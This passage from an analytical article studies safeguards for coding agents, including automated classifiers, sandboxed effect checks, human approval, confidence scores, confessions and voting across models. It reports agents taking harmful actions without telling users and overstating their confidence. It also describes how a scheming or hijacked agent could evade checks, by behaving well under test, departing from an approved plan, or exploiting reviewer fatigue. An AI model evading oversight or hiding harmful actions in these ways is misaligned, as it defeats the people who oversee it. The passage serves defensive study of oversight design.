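A stricter setting then reduces misses only by adding false alarms. Stating the rule reduced both, and their sums fell to between 10% and 29%.

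Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rule. When Yang and colleagues upgraded the model behind the check, Codex and Qwen Code had about as many misses as before. Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. Its false alarms on 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

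Stating the rule also helped the agents: none of them attempted an unauthorized action when they repeated all the tasks with the rule included. However, the rules came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real users would have to think of them in advance. None of the earlier unauthorized actions came from an attack, so the result doesn't show that a stated rule would restrain a hijacked agent.

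A clear rule helps only if it affects the reviewer's decision. In one Codex run, the reviewer rated 30 unauthorized actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and it approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the effects were small or reversible.

Another remedy is to ignore the user's consent where misreading it would do too much harm. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which cover sending code or secrets to outsiders. The classifier is supposed to block these actions even if the user asked for them, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This protects against both overeager and hijacked agents, but it also blocks transfers the user wants.

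### Harm that the command doesn't show

A check can also miss a dangerous action whose text looks harmless. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command that rebuilds a project. A file in the project determines whether the command removes only temporary files or also deletes the source code. A programmer could have written that file carelessly, or an attacker could have planted it. Clearer consent would not help, because the user may have asked for exactly this command.

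Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, addresses this problem by observing what the command does. It runs the command in an isolated container without network access and gives a language model a short report of the effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

They tested this on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool did hidden damage. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the twins, as one would expect if it couldn't tell them apart. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper replaced its classifier. Both versions used an OpenAI model to judge the actions, so the results test auto mode's design but not Anthropic's own classifier model.

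Predicting an action's effects was a poor substitute for observing them. In a separate comparison outside Claude Code, a model that judged actions from the conversation alone allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects from the project's files, harm fell to 3.9%, but the check still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When the check used observed effects, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and only 1% of the twins were blocked.

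Caper turns the network off because it can't undo effects outside the container. A tool may also behave differently on a later run. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the system. Observing a command's effects also doesn't establish what the user wanted. For example, a report that a command deleted three branches doesn't show whether the user had agreed to lose them.

### What the classifier doesn't read

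Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that a branch is its own. Removing it protects against both a hijacked or misaligned agent, which might make such a claim to deceive the classifier, and a mistaken agent, which might make the claim because it believes it.

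Leaving out the agent's messages and the tool outputs also seems to improve accuracy. Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received both, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read and included more of the agent's own account. A version that received only the agent's actions had the fewest misses, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its check reads the explanation that the agent writes alongside each action, because the explanation can show why the action is necessary. This could help with unusual but legitimate work, but it also gives the agent a chance to persuade the check.

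Anthropic removes tool outputs from the classifier's input because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Without them, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs this information, because an action such as sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong whatever prompted it.

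That argument works less well for jobs and branches, whose owners may appear only in a tool's output. In a test with nine models and a common checking procedure, Yang and colleagues found that checks given the rule missed 60% of unauthorized job cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. Across all types of action, however, the outputs didn't reduce misses when the request left the rule out.

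Tool outputs can help a check recognize an accidental failure, but they also give an attacker a way to influence the check. One compromise is to give the check only selected facts that ordinary software has collected. After outside red-teaming, Anthropic began giving its classifier information about whether a code repository is public and whether a command might discard unsaved work. *ToolFence* (2026) instead labels each value in an action as coming from the user, a named tool or the model. Such a label could show that the agent copied a job number from a list, but not whose job it was.

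### When most alarms are false

The rarer harmful actions are, the more of a check's blocks are false alarms. If a share *p* of actions is harmful, the check's miss rate is *m* and its false alarm rate is *f*, then the share of its blocks that are false alarms is

(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *p*(1 − *m*)].

Nobody has published a reliable value of *p* for everyday work with agents, so the table uses three invented values, together with auto mode's March rates for real actions (*m* = 17% and *f* = 0.4%).

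| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are false alarms | Same, with the fast filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 83% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 32% | 90% |

False alarms outnumber correct blocks unless at least about one action in 200 is harmful. This is tolerable in auto mode because the agent can usually retry once after a false alarm without interrupting the user. It would be a bigger problem for a security team that investigated every block to find attackers. If 100 of 100,000 actions were accidents and one was an attempted data theft, the team would have to look through nearly 500 blocks to find the attempted theft.

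The number of refusals is a poor measure of a check's value. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a refusal, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. One can't tell how much harm the check prevented without knowing how long the sessions were and how many refusals were correct.

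False alarms also add up when a check applies many rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that give a probability for each rule, using 2,643 synthetic actions. With one-sentence definitions of 23 rules, the eight best models had false alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.7% per rule, but they interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. One of these models, Jev 1.14, had a rate of 2.5% per rule. If its errors had been independent across rules, it would have interrupted about 44% of harmless actions. It interrupted 31%, probably because several rules often misfired on the same action.

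When Beno added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, Jev 1.14 interrupted only 4.8% of harmless actions, and its miss rate per rule fell from 10.7% to 1.8%. As in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, more precise rules reduced both kinds of error. Part of the improvement comes from how the answers were scored, though. The correct answers followed the fuller rules, so some answers counted as errors under the short definitions may have been reasonable, narrower readings of them.

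### Flagged sessions with and without auto mode

To find out whether auto mode reduces harm in real use, Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Manual approval also had the higher rate at every other severity level tested.

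This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentages depend on which sessions were flagged. Suppose equal numbers of people use each mode and 63 sessions in each group involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. Something like this could happen if the systems also flag dangerous attempts that auto mode blocked. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggered a flag or give the number of sessions in each group.

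Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems, so users who followed that advice would have put the sessions that could do the most damage in the manual group. Even in manual sessions, a person may not have seen every command, because about half of active command-line users had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

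Other differences could favor manual approval. For example, auto mode sessions probably run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm. The direction of the overall bias is unclear. Anthropic's separate experiment with paid testers avoids the selection problem by comparing people and auto mode on the same commands, but it doesn't measure harm in real work. To measure that, researchers would need to assign sessions to each mode at random and count the harm in every session, including those that no safety system flagged.

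## Human approval and the agent's own reports

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. A user may know things that no automated check can detect, such as who still needs an old branch. But the user has to be paying attention when a dangerous command comes up among mostly harmless ones.

### The 1,053-tester study

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of people and its automated check. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

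The testers blocked 143 of the commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same ones. The published counts are enough to work out the overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. The person would have had to answer every prompt for that extra 0.6 percentage points.

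The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of those the classifier missed (6 of 116). They would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors were unrelated to the classifier's. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a shortfall if the individual results were independent of one another. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so they may not be. If it used only a few dozen, most of the 116 misses could come from a handful of commands that look harmless to both people and the classifier.

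The value of a second reviewer depends on the share *r* of the first reviewer's misses that the second one catches:

combined miss rate = (classifier's miss rate) × (1 − *r*).

The combined miss rate here is 11.0% × 94.8%, or 10.4%. A reviewer who caught 80% of the classifier's misses would lower it to 2.2%. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on an inattentive reviewer as a second check, but it doesn't show that attentive reviewers are useless.

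The study also doesn't show how well people would protect their own data or judge other kinds of commands. Owners might be more careful than the testers, who had no data of their own at stake, and owners know which of their files matter. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer subtle mistakes or commands that an attacker had disguised as routine work. Anthropic did not publish how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, so the comparison covers only the dangerous commands they missed.

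The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. An accident can happen at any point in a session, so the average block rate is a fair estimate of the share of accidents people would catch. An attacker who can choose the moment will wait until late, when people are least likely to block a dangerous command.

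### Approval habits

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this to "approval fatigue", but the percentage alone isn't enough to establish the cause. If one command in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all commands. The planted commands are better evidence because they show that people approve dangerous commands too.

Brain imaging provides some evidence for fatigue. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* found that the brain's response to security warnings weakens as they repeat, although the repetitions came much closer together than they would in ordinary work.

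Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Many of these users presumably just want a different approach, so the rejections are evidence that users engage with plans but not that they catch harm. Still, a plan to delete twelve branches on the server would probably alert a user who meant to delete only the copies on their own machine. Reviewing a plan doesn't help with anything the agent decides later. For example, the agent at PocketOS chose to delete a volume only after it ran into a credential problem. A misaligned agent could also present a harmless plan and then depart from it.

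Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which has much the same effect because interpreters run whatever code they receive. It's unclear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of the half who had written rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

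Experience also seems to make people more willing to approve actions automatically. According to a summary of Anthropic's research posted on a forum of CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they appear to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work against an error that develops slowly, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

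### Why people miss rare events

Psychologists have studied this problem in searches for rare objects, such as weapons in luggage. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven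 of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed earlier.

The clinic and the laboratory session differed in more than the rarity of cancer. But lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the cancers the radiologists missed in the clinic, since they believed they were reading real patients' scans. They also found 70% of the cancers there, while Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of commands. Attentive experts may therefore do much better than the testers did, though reading a scan is very different from reading a command.

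Researchers disagree about the cause. They often separate a person's sensitivity, *d*′, which measures how well the person can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, *c*, which measures how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. If *H* is the share of targets that the person reports, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *z* converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, then

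*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity didn't change significantly. Expertise made no significant difference. Immediate feedback made this shift larger, presumably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which suggests the published average is somewhat too high.

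Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether their minds had been on the task. Mind wandering explained most of the effect in most of their analyses, though they do not claim it explains all of it.

The radiologists' results are consistent with a bit of both. When cancers are rare, the criterion calculated from their pooled rates rises from about −0.3 to 0.2, and sensitivity falls from about 1.8 to 1.4. The two problems need different remedies. Reviewers who demand too much evidence before refusing could learn to refuse more readily, though they would also raise more false alarms. This won't help reviewers who are thinking about something else, who need fewer prompts or shorter sessions.

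An automated check changes how rare dangerous commands are among the commands a person reviews, and the effect depends heavily on which ones the person sees. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the check has auto mode's March error rates for real actions, missing 17% of harmful actions and flagging 0.4% of harmless ones.

| What the person reviews | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|
| Every action | 1 in 1,000 |
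| Only actions the check blocked | About 1 in 6 |
| Only actions the check allowed | About 1 in 5,900 |

A person who reviews blocked actions can expect to see harmful ones regularly, but the only errors they can correct are false alarms. The harmful actions that the control failed to block are all among the allowed actions, where people are least likely to notice them because they are so rare.

### Planted tests and deliberate distraction

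Many countries keep airport screeners alert by inserting fake images of weapons into bag scans. A company could plant dangerous-looking prompts that do nothing when approved. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested how far the benefit of planted targets extends. Students searched for two rare letters, T and O, and the researchers added searches that always contained a target. When every planted target was the same letter, the students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other.

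Planted prompts are likely to help most with the kinds of failure a team already knows about. If the team bases them on past accidents, reviewers should get better at catching similar accidents, but an attacker can choose a kind of harm that nobody planted. To protect against that, the team would have to vary the prompts widely and include harms that haven't yet occurred.

An attacker can also make reviewers less attentive. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that in under 20 minutes, trained, motivated security analysts can start to get worse at spotting threats, and that attackers can cause this decline by flooding them with harmless signals. A confused agent may tire its user in the same way by asking for permission too often, but it doesn't time a dangerous request to exploit the user's fatigue.

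Attentive reviewers may still miss a problem that causes no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, defective code that passed the automated tests, or defective code that failed them. Participants readily noticed the failures that the tests exposed, but often missed the defects that passed the tests while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defects, and others misread evidence of them.

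A mistaken deletion can be just as silent, since the command to delete a colleague's branch succeeds without an error message. But some accidents produce visible errors, which an attacker has every reason to avoid, and these errors bring the user's attention back. In preliminary interviews, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues that finding an AI citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

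### Confidence scores

People could review more effectively if the agent told them which actions needed attention. This works only if the agent recognizes that something may be wrong and reports it truthfully. An honest agent told to delete "old branches" can ask whether that includes those on the server if it isn't sure. If it is confident that the branches are its own, it has no reason to ask. A hijacked or misaligned agent can describe the deletion as routine and draw the user's attention elsewhere.

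*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents predict success on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, a second agent using the same model inspected the proposed change, which it could not run, and estimated the probability that it was correct. The researchers also asked for an estimate before any work began. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

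| Model | Predicted success, after the attempt | Actual success | Ranking score, before the attempt | Ranking score, after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, even though the agents had less information at that point. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the agent's confidence, as it seems to have done for the people who missed silent defects.

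These estimates would be a poor way to decide what a person should check. Across the three models, 72% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, so a company that sent a reviewer only work rated below 70% would miss those failures. When the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the share fell to 45%, which is still a high miss rate.

Kaddour and colleagues corrected the overconfidence by rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to match its actual success rate, which cut the average calibration error from 42 percentage points to one. But this kind of rescaling leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so it can't help anyone choose which work to check. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks could be perfectly calibrated by estimating a 35% chance of success for every task.

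Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench's airline tasks, but not on GAIA. For agents that can ask for clarification, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence was consistently too high but still useful for ranking cases. More reasoning doesn't seem to help, since it had virtually no effect on calibration in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026).

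Developers can also estimate confidence without asking the agent. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) extracted features from the record of a whole run and gave them to a simple separate model, which outperformed strong alternatives on eight benchmarks. But a model that learns from ordinary failures may not recognize a successful attack, because a hijacked agent can carry out its new instructions smoothly.

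All these scores concern whether the agent will complete its task, but a person approving an action also needs to know whether the user authorized it. An overeager agent may be correctly confident that its command will delete the branches, even if the user never authorized the deletion.

### Requests for help and confessions

Agents do ask for help on their own initiative. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to the summary posted at CFA UK. These questions are especially useful when a request is ambiguous, because the user often knows the answer and the agent can't find it anywhere else.

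An agent might not ask the user even when it has seen a good reason to. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens, on tasks where one page contained a fact that made the requested action harmful. When that page was on the route to the decision, DeepSeek agents received the fact every time but still took the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. In three sets of results, agents took the harmful action without telling the user in 77%, 50% and 15% of runs, and they took it and told the user in less than 2% of runs in each set.

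Developers can train models to report more openly on what they did after finishing a task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report, on request, about whether it followed its instructions. During training, a grader rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and an admission never lowered the reward for the main answer. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled the sentences with those counts, but the labels were wrong, and it admitted this in its confession.

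OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability, across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess. This seems to be a share of all responses, so the miss rate, meaning the share of violations the model didn't confess, depends on how often it broke its instructions. The miss rate would be about 9% if the model did so in half of its responses and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

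Almost all the missing confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize that it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore seem best suited to overeager behavior and shortcuts that the model recognizes as such, and worst suited to honest mistakes. They also come after the action, so they can't undo a password leak, though a quick confession can help someone restore a deleted branch while a copy still exists.

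It is less clear how well confessions would work for a scheming model. OpenAI's tests included some meant to elicit scheming, and the model usually confessed. In another experiment, OpenAI gave the model a grader that it could fool. As the model learned to fool the grader, its main answers got worse but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is generally easier than inventing a coherent story that will pass the grader. That may not hold for a capable model that has planned its story in advance, or one that expects a confession to interfere with its goals.

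### Visible reasoning and one-way reports

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal a doubt or motive that the final answer leaves out. METR's investigators relied on this reasoning to work out why agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for overseeing models. Even an accurate record of an agent's reasoning may not reveal an honest mistake, because the agent will state its false belief as fact.

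A misleading report does the most damage when it persuades someone to check less. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its classifier for this reason, but a person reading an approval prompt may have little other information. Designers can reduce the risk by letting the agent's reports add checks but never remove them. A low confidence score, a question or an admission can then trigger human review, but the usual checks still apply when the agent gives a reassuring explanation. This makes use of an honest agent's doubts without letting a dishonest agent avoid checks by sounding confident.

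The agent could still raise so many needless doubts that its reviewers stop reading them. To prevent this, designers can limit how many requests each reviewer receives in a session and make any further actions wait.

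## Repeated runs, voting and second models

Human reviewers get tired, but a company can repeat an automated check as many times as its budget allows and take a vote, or run a different model as a second check. This works against failures that are unlikely to recur in the same way, which includes many accidental ones. But some failures happen every time, and an attacker will look for those.

### Errors that repetition removes

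Suppose a model estimates the probability that a branch is safe to delete, and someone asks it the same question many times. The estimates will differ somewhat. Bias is the gap between their average and the right answer, and variance measures how widely they scatter around that average. The expected squared error of one estimate is

error = bias² + variance.

Averaging *n* independent runs divides the variance by *n* and leaves the bias alone:

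error after *n* runs = bias² + variance / *n*.

Take a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08 (invented numbers):

| Runs averaged | Squared bias | Remaining variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| No limit | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The first three extra runs remove 0.06 of the error, the next twelve remove only 0.015, and no number of runs gets below 0.02.

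Tasks that an agent either completes or fails work similarly. Two agents can both score 80% on a single pass through a benchmark but benefit differently from repeated runs. One has an 80% chance of success on every task, so the majority result of five independent runs is right 94% of the time. The other always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it stays at 80% however often it runs.

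Honest mistakes can be occasional or consistent. An agent that occasionally misreads a list of branches will probably read it correctly next time. An agent that cannot know that a branch belongs to a colleague will be wrong every time. The permission checks that Yang and colleagues tested had the same problem, because the rule they needed was not in the request and asking again would not have supplied it.

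In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues confirmed the arithmetic on a real model. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias did not change.

Averaging is harder to apply to actions, since there is no average of deleting a branch and keeping it. Hägele and colleagues accept that combining several attempts may be impractical where actions are irreversible. A check avoids this problem because judging a proposed command five times does not change the system. An agent can also draft several plans before it carries one out.

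### A forecast of industrial accidents

How much repetition can help depends on how real errors divide between bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tests included GPQA, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench and questions about a model's attitude to risky behavior. They generally ran each question at least 30 times and calculated

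error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

using a version of the formula suited to each kind of answer. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means that its errors are all scatter. The invented example above starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.5 after four runs.

Across all the tasks and models, errors were more scattered on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became more scattered or stayed about the same, and that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

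They forecast from this that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about models that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal because training rewarded it.

Critics objected that incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence of 99.9%, but it hardly ever errs, and the score doesn't show how much harm its rare errors do. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0. The researchers replied that they wanted to know what the remaining failures look like, not how many there are, and they revised their post to make this clearer.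 Their reply is a fair account of what the score means, but anyone estimating losses still needs to know how often failures happen and how much harm they do.

Another complaint was that the study rules out scheming by assumption, because most of its tests have a known right answer, which a model hiding its aims could give. One of the researchers responded that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome that nobody intended. This is right for the occasions when the schemer acts. But a schemer that behaves well in every test adds to neither bias nor variance, and one that chooses at random when to act adds to the variance, even though its failures are deliberate. The measurements are therefore very weak evidence about whether future models will scheme.

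The link between long reasoning and scattered errors could also arise because hard questions produce both. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing runs on the same question. Errors were much more scattered in runs longer than the median, while accuracy was about the same. Critics pointed out that on some questions a long argument can plausibly reach more of the possible answers than a short one, whatever model is reasoning. Telling models to reason for longer made errors slightly less scattered for every model except Sonnet 4, so length itself is probably not the cause.

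The correlation is still useful to a designer because it suggests that repeated runs help more on long tasks than on short ones. The forecast is much more speculative. The research dates from the summer of 2025, and current agents take on far longer tasks than those models could.

### Votes with a shared weakness

Voting does for verdicts what averaging does for estimates. If three checkers each misjudge a share *e* of cases, independently of one another, then the majority is wrong in a share

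3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

of cases. With *e* = 5%, that is 0.7%.

Now suppose that 2% of cases defeat all three checkers, while each checker still errs on 5% of cases overall. On the remaining 98% of cases, each errs independently about 3.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong about 0.28% of the time. The majority's overall error rate is then 2% + 98% × 0.28%, or about 2.3%, which is about three times the rate for independent checkers. Testing each checker separately would not reveal this difference, because each would show a 5% error rate either way.

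| Checkers voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 2% of cases defeat all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 2.0% |

Beyond three checkers, the vote gains almost nothing. The 2% acts as the squared bias did in the earlier example.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses the same kind of limit to compare many parallel runs with one agent that thinks for longer. In its simplest model, the limit is the error rate of one run times the correlation between runs, so an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.4 give a limit of 2%. With a large enough budget, parallel runs are better if this limit is lower than the single agent's error rate once more thinking stops helping.

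A stricter voting rule, which blocks an action whenever any of the three checkers objects, does not remove the limit either. About one in 8,000 harmful actions would get through if the checkers' errors were independent, but with the shared weakness, 2% would still get through. If each checker also has an independent false alarm rate of 1%, the stricter rule blocks about 3% of harmless actions, compared with 0.03% for a majority vote.

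Whatever counts the votes can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this in their formula:

system failure = *v* + (1 − *v*)Φ,

where *v* is the probability that the voter fails and Φ is the probability that at least two of three agents do. However many agents vote, the system fails at least as often as the voter does. This is a reason to count votes with a simple program outside the agents' reach. A language model that reads the agents' arguments and picks a winner would have errors of its own, and a persuasive agent might influence it.

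Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting on reading a chemical's official hazard statements from images of a web page. They ran three models ten times on each of nine substances. On the seven substances with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70. Voting protected the system against its weakest model, but a team that already knew which model was best would have done at least as well by using it alone. Nine substances are too few to settle whether voting is really worse than using the best model.

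### How often models fail together

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers failed on the same problems. The best model solved 83.6% of 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 (5.2%). A vote, or a program that picks one model for each question, can only return an answer that some model gave, so even a perfect choice could get no more than 94.8% right.

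Engineers often judge a group of models by how strongly the errors of each pair correlate. Chen shows that these correlations don't determine how often the whole group fails. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and each pair misses the same action 1% of the time, as independent checkers would. If all three were independent, they would miss the same action 0.1% of the time, but the actual rate could be as low as 0 or as high as 1%. When any one checker's objection is enough to block an action, this rate is the system's miss rate, and testing the checkers in pairs can't determine it.

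Chen used the correlations between all pairs of the 67 models to predict that all of them would fail together on 2.3% of the mathematics problems. The measured rate was 5.2%, more than twice as high. All the models failed together on only 17 problems, but the 95% confidence interval for the measured rate, 3.0% to 8.1%, still excludes the prediction.

The test's format strongly affected how often every model failed on the same question. When a group of 52 models answered GPQA's science questions as multiple choice, at least one was right on each of the 130 questions that all of them had answered. No model was right on 10 of the 79 questions that models also answered without the options. With four options and dozens of models, some model will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck. Similarly, if many checkers each choose "allow" or "block", at least one will probably block a dangerous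 action, but at least one will probably block a harmless action too.

Two models can fail on the same question but give different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often the wrong answers match. In a set of 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random choice would have given 33%. In another set, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time instead of the expected 13%. Such agreement lets a wrong answer win a vote, whereas three different wrong answers would show that something was wrong.

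Models from the same developer or with the same basic design made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. A company that picks the three best models available may therefore get less independence than it expects, even if each comes from a different developer.

This also affects a second model that checks the work of the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever both models made the same mistake. This effect was often stronger for models from the same company. The grading model also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

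Neither study involved agents' actions, so the overlap for checks on dangerous commands was not measured. The closest figure in that setting is for a different pairing, Anthropic's testers and its classifier. The testers caught only 5% of the commands the classifier had missed.

A second model is more useful than a second run of the same model, provided that it is nearly as accurate. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark and two points less accurate on an easier mix, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But when the models were about equally accurate, a group of three different models beat three runs of the single best model by 2.7 points on average. In that comparison, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80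 between repeated runs.

Giving the second checker different information may help more than using a different model. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, stating the missing rule sharply reduced misses, and two excellent models without that rule would probably have missed much the same actions. One checker could read the user's request and the command, while another reads a report of what the command did in an isolated copy of the project. They would then be less likely to miss the same harmful actions, though both might still miss a deletion that only the branch's owner would recognize as harmful.

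### Twenty-seven programs for one job

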